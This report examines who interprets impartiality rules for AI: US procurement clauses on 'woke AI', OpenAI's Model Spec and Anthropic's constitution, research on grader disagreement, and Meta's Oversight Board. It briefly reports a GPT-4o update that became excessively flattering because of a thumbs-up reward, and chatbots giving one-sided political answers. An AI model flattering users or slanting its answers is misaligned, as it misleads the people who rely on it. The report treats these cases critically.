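In practice, contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, interpret the rule. At the Energy Department, only they can say definitively how the letter affects a contract.

Other agencies have applied the principles differently. The Interior Department's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026) tells contracting officers to require compliance with M-26-04 but leaves the wording to them and the department's lawyers. The IRS (2026), the federal tax agency, kept the order's reference to DEI in its staff manual and has an internal team that helps employees interpret the principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that an October memo made compliance mandatory across the military but let each part adapt the template clauses.

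The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies to use, changed its approach during 2026. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as a dogma and left out the exception for judgments a user asks for. It would also have let the government test models against benchmarks it did not have to reveal, so a vendor could have failed a test without learning what it contained.

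Companies still objected to a revised draft of the GSA clause in June. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics. A trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI called the requirements hard to implement because language models produce answers that are only probable. It asked that companies be required to make commercially reasonable efforts, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of American reporting.

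GSA largely accepted this in its final clause, which took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA dropped the ban on partisan judgments and now requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model's answers factual and objective. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model "at any time". GSA also capped the removal costs a vendor might owe at 25 percent of the affected order. Vendors must report their own material violations within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

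The order still binds the agencies that buy through GSA, so they may have to add neutrality terms of their own.

Neither the order nor M-26-04 sets up a committee to advise vendors. A vendor can ask the contracting officer, but the answer does not bind other agencies. A Pennsylvania judge who follows advice she requested is assured that this will count in her favour, but a vendor has no such assurance unless it gets the answer written into its contract.

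### One disputed summary

Suppose an analyst at the Energy Department asks an AI assistant to summarize the debate over a carbon tax. The answer contains three paragraphs of arguments for the tax and one sentence against it. The analyst reports the answer as partisan.

The report can go to the vendor or through the department's own process. Under the Energy Department's clause, the vendor sorts the reports it receives and summarizes them for the government when the contracting officer asks. If the officer never asks, a report sent only to the vendor may not reach the government.

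If the contracting officer takes up the report, the first consideration is how the analyst worded the request. A request for the best arguments in favour of the tax would fall under the exception, but this analyst asked for a summary of the debate.

The officer then has to judge accuracy and balance separately. If the answer correctly reports that most economists in a survey supported the tax, the truth-seeking principle is a reason to keep that sentence, even though it helps one side. Leaving out a major objection, such as the cost to poorer households, is harder to defend. The clause has no rule for an accurate answer that puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage.

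One answer also proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The vendor or the department could ask the question fifty times and compare the results with answers about a policy that the other side favours. The vendor can treat the reported answer as an isolated fault if only a few answers are lopsided, but the officer has grounds for a notice if nearly all of them favour the same side. The vendor might then rewrite the system prompt and repeat the test, and it would face the heavier penalties only if the rewrite didn't fix the problem.

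The table gives the likely result under four versions of the rule if the tests show a consistent slant towards the tax.

| Version | Standard | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order and M-26-04 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, and no intentional, hidden partisan judgments | Depends on whether the developer intended the slant and disclosed it |
| Energy Department clause | Default answers must not promote or disadvantage any viewpoint | Violation, even if nobody intended the slant |
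| GSA's first draft | Commercial efforts to keep the system neutral, and no intentional partisan judgments | Violation if the slant was deliberate, even if disclosed, or if the vendor made too little effort |
| GSA's final clause | Reasonable efforts towards factual and objective answers | Violation only if the vendor's efforts fell short, but the government can suspend the model anyway |

Two agencies could therefore buy the same model, see the same answers and reach different conclusions, and no central body is responsible for reconciling those conclusions. OMB could issue new guidance, but M-26-04 gives vendors no way to appeal to OMB.

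### What review a vendor has

Like California's judicial conduct commission, the contracting officer decides whether there was a breach and chooses the penalty, but a court can review the result. Under the Contract Disputes Act, a vendor can challenge a termination for default before a board of contract appeals or the US Court of Federal Claims. The vendor would have to rely on its contract, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

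The Court of Federal Claims does not automatically defer to executive orders. The law firm Pillsbury's *Executive Orders Don't Trump the FAR* describes an August 2025 case in which the IRS cited an order on digital payments to justify awarding a scanning contract without competition. The court rejected that justification. The case concerned the award of a contract, so it is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat the termination of a contract because an AI system gave partisan answers.

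A company that loses a bid because an agency considers its model partisan can protest the award. But according to the blog Inside Government Contracts, the federal appeals court for contract cases has ruled that only actual or prospective bidders may protest. Agencies often buy models through resellers, so a developer that did not bid may have to depend on its reseller to protest.

Review also offers little protection against decisions that need no finding of bias. The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience or decline to renew it. An agency that dislikes a model's political slant could use these powers without testing the model for bias.

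Congress could investigate how agencies use the rules, but a separate executive order may make that harder. CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* reported in November 2026 that contractors must consult the White House before they respond to Congress, or risk losing their contracts. They must also withhold material that the administration considers privileged, according to Wakeman's *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (2026).

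### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no termination, formal complaint or lawsuit under Executive Order 14319 is publicly known. Agencies may have received user reports or sent notices to vendors, but M-26-04 does not require them to publish either. California's commission, by contrast, publishes annual figures even for its private penalties.

In a related dispute, 19 states and Washington, D.C., sued in June 2026 over a separate order that restricts contractors' own DEI activities, according to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*. That order covers contractors' conduct, not their models' answers.

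The other dispute involved Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use, and early in 2026 the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. 商傳媒 reports that Trump called the company radical left and "woke", that the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic sued. Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security.

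The Anthropic dispute shows that the administration could exclude a company it called "woke" without testing its model for bias or giving it time to correct a fault. The dispute was about military use, however, so it does not show that officials have misused the neutrality rules.

### The buyer's case and the critics' case

The government has a strong claim to choose what it buys. Officials may use AI to draft letters or answer the public's questions, and people of every party should be able to trust the results. The order covers only purchases, and says the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work.

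There is also some evidence that chatbots have a political slant to correct. The Washington Post tested leading chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues, 商傳媒 reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent, and never gave only the right-leaning view. Such results depend on which questions the testers choose and how they classify the answers, but they give a buyer good reason to run its own tests.

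Supporters can also point out that the rules rely mainly on disclosure. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that M-26-04 does not ban any particular model. The point about disclosure fits the memorandum better than the Energy Department's clause, which a vendor can break even after disclosing everything.

Critics object that the officials who define neutrality have a political stake in how it is defined. The president chooses OMB's director and the heads of agencies, and many political questions concern the president's own policies. The people responsible for a policy may see an accurate summary of its failures as partisan.

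The order's definition of DEI makes this worse because it covers the use of concepts like "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Social scientists study both. A model that accurately summarized their research would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but an official could still call the answer ideological. A later president could also rewrite the order and name a conservative idea as the dogma to avoid.

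In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked GSA to remove the principles from its draft because they were ill-defined. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the final clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but feared that officials could label any content "ideological" and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had joined EPIC's request, thought an official could still pressure a vendor, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

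The legal website Lawfare called the principles great to aim for but hard to enforce, because models' answers vary at random and bias is inherent in their data. Testing many answers can deal with the random variation but can't determine which answer is neutral. A vendor that disagrees with the government about which answer is neutral risks losing a large customer.

Vendors may therefore adjust their models before anyone complains, leaving no notices or terminations to count. Researchers could check for this by regularly asking the government and commercial versions of a model the same political questions. A change in the government version alone would suggest that the contract rules had an effect. If both versions changed, the cause would be harder to identify, because developers also revise their models for other customers.

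## AI developers as interpreters of their own impartiality rules

The federal rules apply only to models that agencies buy. For most other people who use ChatGPT or Claude, the developer, OpenAI or Anthropic, wrote the impartiality rule. Each company publishes a document on how its models should behave, trains them to follow it, grades their answers and decides when to change the text.

### What the two documents require

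OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to take an objective point of view by default, but lets users ask it to argue from anywhere on the political spectrum. It ranks instructions by authority, from rules nobody can override to rules that a hint from the user can change. Objectivity ranks between these, and only an explicit instruction can override it. The aim is to make any change of stance visible, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). An analyst who sounds like an environmentalist and asks for a summary of the carbon tax debate should get the same summary as anyone else.

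OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through ChatGPT's system messages, which are the company's standing instructions to the model. Like the federal order, this promise covers only intentional slant.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the revision changed some defaults. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

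Anthropic released a new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that it relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and by default not to volunteer political opinions. Anthropic had earlier described its goal as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement, according to Fortune (2025). Judges have to look impartial, and Anthropic likewise wants Claude to avoid being seen as conservative or liberal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*.

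None of this wording settles the dispute over the carbon tax summary. A reader could take "balanced" to mean giving each side the same space or giving more space to the side with more expert support. Someone has to choose between these readings before a model can learn either.

### Who can change the rules

Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Outsiders have no vote, but they can send comments through feedback forms or criticise the document publicly. OpenAI also gathers the public's views through a process called collective alignment, which its *Model Release Notes* credit with several improvements in September 2025.

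Anthropic likewise decides what goes into its constitution. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a more open procedure that the company once tested. About 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The project rewrote the statements that won enough support within each of the opinion groups it identified as training principles. Some proposals contradicted each other. For example, one was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers had to filter out such conflicts, so even this procedure left them with a good deal of discretion.

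Both companies let anyone copy or adapt their documents, but an adapted copy has no effect on ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI changed the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, whereas the American Bar Association has revised its model code for judges twice since 1972. Frequent revision lets a developer fix a bad rule quickly but makes it harder for outsiders to know which version a given answer should have followed.

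OpenAI explains its rules partly through examples, which usually pair a good answer with a bad one. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, while the bad one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI compares its rules to a written constitution, which also needs "explicit rulings to resolve messy cases", but it deliberately includes few examples.

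The drafters choose the questions in these examples, unlike in a judicial committee's advisory opinions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October have obvious answers and so do not teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases. Neither company appears to regularly publish decisions on answers that users have disputed.

### From written rule to trained behaviour

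A model does not learn to be even-handed just because its developer publishes a rule. The best-known method for training a model to follow written rules is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes the method in two phases.

In the first phase, a model that only follows instructions answers a large set of problematic requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers.

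In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers to the same request, and an AI grader picks the answer in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle. The developer then trains the model on these choices through reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of answer the grader preferred more likely. According to Azar, Anthropic uses its 2026 constitution in similar ways, to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses.

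The grader therefore does much of the interpreting. If it consistently scores carbon tax summaries higher when they give both sides equal space, the model will learn to write them that way, even if the rule's drafters wanted summaries weighted by evidence. A principle like "minimize harm" raises the same problem, because one grader may apply it only to physical injury while another also applies it to hurt feelings or damaged reputations.

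He and colleagues compare writing the rules to legislation, grading to the work of a court, and training to enforcement. A court usually gives reasons that a higher court can review, and it can consult earlier rulings, accepted methods of interpretation, and the drafters' records of what they meant. Constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards, and a grader normally chooses between two answers without publicly explaining why.

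### How OpenAI checks compliance

OpenAI also uses graders to test finished models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each conversation has a rubric, a short note on what counts as compliance. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies.

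The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric. It scores the answer from 1 to 7 and explains the score. OpenAI takes the median of five scores and counts only a 6 or 7 as compliant.

To check the rubrics, researchers wrote sample answers, labelled them by hand and compared the labels with the grader's verdicts. When the two differed, they investigated whether the rubric, the grader or the human was wrong, which works as a kind of internal appeal. The rubrics are the closest thing OpenAI has to published rulings, although they mostly cover simple, everyday requests.

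The compliance rate rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test does not weight conversations by importance or by how often they occur in real use. Some of the rise comes from testing older models against rules written after their training. The test also has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, too few to establish much about any single rule, such as political objectivity.

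GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also received the highest score. It may have followed the rules best, so the result does not prove favouritism. But a model that misreads a clause will probably make the same mistake when it answers and when it grades, and the test would count that mistake as compliance. Having another company's model grade the same conversations would help to detect this.

Some failures appear only after release. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages flattery. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. The rule was clear, but another part of the training worked against it. Political balance could fail the same way if users give more thumbs up to answers that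 match their views.

OpenAI treats a mismatch between a model and the Model Spec as a serious bug, and fixes it by changing the model's behaviour or the document. Rewriting the document is reasonable if the rule was a mistake, but it also lets the company end a breach of its own rule by changing the rule, which no judge facing discipline can do.

### Measuring disagreement between graders

A team from Princeton University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (He et al.) tested how often reasonable graders disagree about the same rule. They took 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and 5,000 real conversations between people and AI from WildChat, a public dataset. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the AI's side of each conversation complied with a rule.

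The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of results is. If a share *p* of the graders finds that an answer complies and the rest find that it does not, the disagreement *D* is:

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

*D* is 0 if all the graders agree and 1 if they split evenly. With five graders, a 4–1 split gives about 0.72 and a 3–2 split about 0.97.

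For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one grader disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Two rules caused disagreement in more than 85 percent of conversations. One required answers to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The other, which is close to an impartiality rule, required answers to "clearly recognize" a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

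These figures probably overstate how much graders disagree in actual training. The original rules were for choosing the better of two answers, but the researchers turned them into requirements that a single answer either meets or breaks. Many ordinary conversations also have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, one grader may pass the answer because it discriminates against nobody, and another may fail it because it recognises no right. The graders would disagree about when the rule applies, but might still agree about what equality requires. Developers' own graders may also be more consistent than these five models.

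The team also wrote twelve instructions telling graders how to interpret the rules, based on methods lawyers use to read statutes. A "narrow" instruction resembles textualism, which means keeping close to the words, and a "broad" one resembles purposivism, which means following the rule's purpose. Without any instruction, the models usually read rules broadly, but this varied. For example, most of them read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

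The researchers then tried each instruction on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Graders with no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. The effect of each instruction depended on the rule. Many instructions reduced disagreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit. A developer would therefore have to test its guidance for an impartiality rule on that rule itself.

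### Rewriting a rule until graders agree

The team's other approach was to change the rule. In principle, the best set of rules *C* is the one that minimises

max *D*(*C*, *s*) + λΩ(*C*)

The first term is the disagreement in the worst conversation *s*. The second penalizes undesirable rewrites, such as very long ones, with weight λ. In practice, the researchers reduced the average disagreement across a set of difficult conversations instead of the disagreement in the worst one.

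The researchers gave one grader model each of the twelve instructions in turn, which produced twelve interpreters. They then picked the five rules that divided these interpreters most and collected conversations with a disagreement of at least 0.9, which means at least four of the twelve dissented from the majority.

In one version, a smaller model was given three of these conversations and proposed ten new wordings. The researchers kept the wording that caused the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early once the improvement fell below 0.01. In another version, they used reinforcement learning to train the smaller model to rewrite the rules, rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original text.

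The table gives the best revision of each rule, with its average disagreement over the 5,000 test conversations.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
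| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72 to 95 percent. For each of these revisions, most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

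However, the first three revisions each turn a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. An answer about spreadsheets neither opposes nor condones torture, so it complies with the ban, as does almost every ordinary answer, and the interpreters have little left to disagree about. An impartiality rule could lose its purpose in the same way. Interpreters would agree almost perfectly on whether an answer complies with "Do not insult any political party," but that rule would permit the lopsided carbon tax summary.

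He and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent interpretation of a rule may not be the one its drafters intended. They also accept that ambiguity can be useful, because a broad rule can cover situations nobody foresaw. Their method is probably most useful for finding the conversations in which a rule is unclear. People could then decide what the rule should require there, as advisory committees do for judges.

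### Testing models for political bias

Both companies also measure political bias directly. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses paired prompts, such as requests for essays for and against a policy, and compares the quality of the answers. The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 percent. All three models are now more than a year old. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company measured and tried to prevent bias before the midterm elections, and sets the aim of "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses".

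A competitor ranked first, which suggests that Anthropic did not simply design a test its own models would win. The choice of what to measure still matters a great deal. In The Washington Post's test, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 still gave many left-leaning answers. The two results are compatible, even apart from the difference in models, because a model can write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax on request and still favour the tax when asked a neutral question. Anthropic's test would not detect that slant, although it is the one that matters most to many users.

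OpenAI published its own study in October 2025, with the stated goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press article, objects that the study never defines bias. The study measures whether ChatGPT presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional political language, or covers contested topics one-sidedly. These are sensible checks, but a model could avoid all three behaviours and still get facts wrong in ways that favour one party.

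Political pressure may also influence what the companies count as neutral. Fortune notes that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder points out that Anthropic's training rewards answers that may include respect for "traditional values and institutions", and concludes that the company was adapting Claude to current political demands. The same evidence could mean that Anthropic was correcting an earlier slant to the left. Anthropic's own test cannot show which explanation is right, because either change would raise Claude's score.

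A developer's test is more useful for tracking change. A company that asks every new model the same questions can tell whether an update made the answers more lopsided. If the company releases the questions and grading instructions, outsiders can repeat the test and use their own grader. They still can't use it to tell how often biased answers occur in real use, because only the developer can study its users' conversations on a large scale.

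### Whether developers should do this work themselves

One argument for letting developers interpret their own impartiality rules is that they can examine the training data, compare unreleased versions of a model and retrain it if something goes wrong. A regulator with a list of biased answers would still have to ask the developer to find the cause.

Developers can also act faster than a commission. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content, according to OpenAI. An outside body that had to notify the company, hear its reply and reach a decision would have taken longer, and people would have kept using the faulty version in the meantime.

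Developers' other advantage is expertise. OpenAI argues that no one person can keep in mind the full range of a model's behaviour, its training and the consequences, so the work needs many specialists. People who know how training works are also more likely to notice when a harmless-looking reward, such as users' ratings, conflicts with a written rule.

These are strong reasons to let developers investigate and correct their models, but they do not justify giving developers the final decision on what counts as balanced. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing how much space a minority view deserves. OpenAI itself concedes that intelligence alone cannot settle questions of value.

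A developer also has its own interests in how its models answer many political questions. The 2025 version of the Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. In March 2026, OpenAI said that the section containing these goals should help resolve ambiguities in the rules. That may be harmless for most requests, but if a user asks about a lawsuit against OpenAI, or about a president whose agencies buy its models, concern for the company's reputation could influence what its graders accept as an objective answer.

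Judge Newman's colleagues held several roles at once, but Congress had written the statute they applied, and a national committee reviewed their decision. An AI developer writes its own rule, and a user who thinks an answer was biased can complain only to the company. Users can switch to another assistant, which gives developers some reason to be fair, but only a weak one when users like the slant or do not notice it.

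If developers disclosed more, others could check their work more easily, and developers would still do that work themselves. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should explain how they make models follow the published rules and report how far they succeed. OpenAI's compliance rates are a step in that direction. Developers have had little independent advice on writing and implementing model specs, so Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) offer guidance in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

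Developers could also publish graders' reasons for a sample of political answers, including answers where graders disagreed or staff overruled them. This would take little extra work where the grader already writes an explanation, as OpenAI's does. But an AI model's explanation may not reflect what produced its score, so outsiders would also need to change details of the answers, such as which party a policy belongs to, and see whether the score changes.

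## An outside board for a company's rules: Meta's Oversight Board

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves what their impartiality rules mean. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given part of this power over its own rules to an outside body, the Oversight Board. Since 2020 the board has reviewed some of Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and Meta has promised to carry out the board's rulings. The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, but Meta can refuse them.

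### The trust and the charter

Four documents govern the board. A trust agreement set up the fund that pays for it, a second agreement created the company that employs its staff, a charter defines its powers, and bylaws cover its procedures.

Meta, then called Facebook, signed the trust agreement in October 2019. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the company cannot revoke the trust, but it has no duty to add money. Nobody can change the trust agreement or the charter without Meta's consent. Changing the charter also requires majorities of both the individual trustees and the board's members. Meta therefore cannot rewrite the board's powers alone, but it can block new ones.

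Facebook chose the first few members, who helped to choose others. Under the plan in Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the board then took over the search for new members, and the trust formally appoints them. In July the board had 20 members from around the world (Oversight Board, 2026). Current and former Meta employees and employees' spouses cannot join, and Meta cannot dismiss a member. These rules protect members from the company, but neither users nor elected officials have any say in who sits on the board.

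### What binds Meta

A user who disagrees with Meta about a post must first appeal to the company. If that fails, the user can appeal to the board, which chooses which cases to hear. Meta can also refer cases to the board.

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of case decision. Standard decisions follow an in-depth review and include recommendations. Summary decisions cover cases in which Meta changed its mind after the board selected the post. Expedited decisions are for emergencies. All three bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law.

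Meta's duty to obey the board comes from its own promise. In the trust agreement, the company states only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on content. A removal order from California's judicial conduct commission, by contrast, has the force of law.

Panels of members should generally defer to the board's past decisions. The board can ask Meta to apply a ruling to other copies of the same post, and Meta does so where technically and operationally feasible.

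In a policy advisory opinion, the board answers a general question from Meta about its policies, much as an advisory committee answers a judge. The opinion doesn't determine what happens to any particular post. Meta must respond publicly to the board's recommendations within 60 days but does not have to follow them.

### A deepfake of a Scottish councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic but fabricated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. The video was apparently made with AI, and the sound did not quite match her face. The album that contained it had more than 5,000 views.

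The councillor and another person reported the video, and both appealed when Meta left it up. No human at Meta reviewed it. The other person then appealed to the board. When the board raised the case with Meta, the company concluded that the video broke none of its rules and did not need an AI label.

The Oversight Board overruled Meta on 17 September 2026 in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. The main disagreement was over Meta's hateful conduct policy. Meta had argued that the words referred only to some refugees. The majority took them as an accusation of sexual violence against refugees as a group, which the policy forbids. A minority thought the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech.

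Both readings are reasonable, because the video uses a slur on refugees to attack a politician. But the attack works only on viewers who accept the slur, which favours the majority's reading.

The members also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Under the misinformation policy, the majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some members preferred a milder label. Others would have removed the video, partly because Meta seldom applies such labels. The bullying policy did not require removal, because it gives public figures less protection than private individuals.

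The decision required Meta to take down the video, ten months after it appeared. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board also ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations. In the councillor's case, the majority wanted more data on when Meta applies its labels and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, but Meta can decline to make those changes.

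### Advice on Community Notes

Meta's Community Notes system lets users add context to other people's posts. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's. An algorithm publishes a note if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful. This agreement serves as a test of impartiality.

Meta introduced the system in the United States in 2025 and then considered using it abroad. It asked the board which features of a country should lead it to exclude that country, and how to weigh them. Meta did not ask whether the notes worked or whether they should replace professional fact-checkers, and the board made no recommendations on either question.

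Meta gave the Oversight Board only general figures, in confidence, so the board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* relies largely on research about the social network X, whose algorithm Meta had adapted. One study found that X published only 8.3 percent of proposed notes, after an average delay of 26 hours.

The board's most interesting argument is about how the algorithm identifies disagreement. It looks only at how contributors rated earlier notes and, at least in X's version, places the contributors along a single line. An expert told the board that this line might separate fans and critics of a football star instead of political opponents. In a country with several overlapping divisions, such as religion, language and caste, two groups could agree on a misleading note about a third, and the algorithm would count their agreement as a sign of balance.

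The board advised Meta to leave out countries in crisis or prolonged conflict and, at least at first, those with a history of large disinformation campaigns. It also advised leaving out repressive countries until Meta could show that it protected contributors' identities. The board said Meta should give more weight to harms that notes might cause than to harms they might fail to prevent. It also recommended that, every six months during the initial expansion, Meta send the board its criteria and evidence of how it had applied them.

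The board published this advice on 26 March 2026. Meta classed the recommendation on weighing and reporting as "implementing in part" in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June. The company promised to consider the board's criteria and to discuss the form of the reports.

Meta later announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. On 10 September the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the decision to test before expanding, but noted that some of those countries had the risk factors described in the opinion. The co-chairs had still not received the first report on Meta's criteria. Meta had also mentioned phasing out fact-checking, and they urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for it.

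### How much the board decides and changes

According to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, the board published more than 200 decisions in a little over five years, out of millions of requests. That is at most about one decision per ten thousand requests, so most people who appeal to the board never get a ruling. California's commission also disciplines few judges, but its staff assess every complaint.

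The board's defenders answer that it chooses cases for what they reveal about Meta's wider practice. That makes the recommendations more important than the rulings, but the board and Meta count adoption differently. Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) say in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that, by the board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80 percent of 326, but this includes recommendations that Meta had only agreed to assess for feasibility.

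Both the company and the board benefit from a high implementation figure. In an appendix covering the second half of 2025, Meta classed 21 of 89 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term, and planned no further updates on the other two. These labels matter for recommendations such as the one on Community Notes, which Meta says it is implementing in part but the board will count as implemented only when the first report arrives.

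Some changes are easier to verify. Engadget reports that Meta adopted new rules on labelling AI content after the board criticised its policy on manipulated media. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company also now gives users more specific notices when it removes posts after formal government reports. An outside auditor could check a sample of the other recommendations by looking for the changes themselves.

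### Rules Meta changed without the board

In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and stopped proactively searching for many kinds of rule-breaking posts. It also rolled back hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. Meta did not consult the board on any of these changes.

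A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, researchers and fact-checkers then called on the members to resign together. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* quotes their view that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". The members stayed and planned to examine the new policy through cases already before them.

Resigning would have drawn attention to the problem but left users with no outside appeal. The board could still apply Meta's rules more strictly than Meta had, as it did with the hateful conduct policy in its ruling on the councillor's video. But it cannot restore a rule that Meta has deleted. Yoshino and Lemos point out that the board also relies on international human rights law, which Meta cannot rewrite. That gives the board grounds to criticise a new rule, though Meta still decides whether to change it.

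### Independence and its limits

The best argument for the board is that it explains its rulings in public. Anyone can read why the majority thought the councillor's video attacked refugees and why some members disagreed, and can hold the board to that reasoning in the next case. An AI developer's graders make similar choices about contested wording, mostly in private. The board also rules against the company that funds it, and its members keep their seats when it does.

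The board's future funding is less secure. It has received more than $280 million from Meta. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Carozza, says the company has committed enough money to keep the board running through 2028. But in April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's budget significantly, might stop paying after 2028 and was referring fewer cases. The trust protects money that Meta has already paid, so Meta cannot take that money back to punish the board for a ruling. But members who want the board to survive still have a reason to avoid alienating the company.

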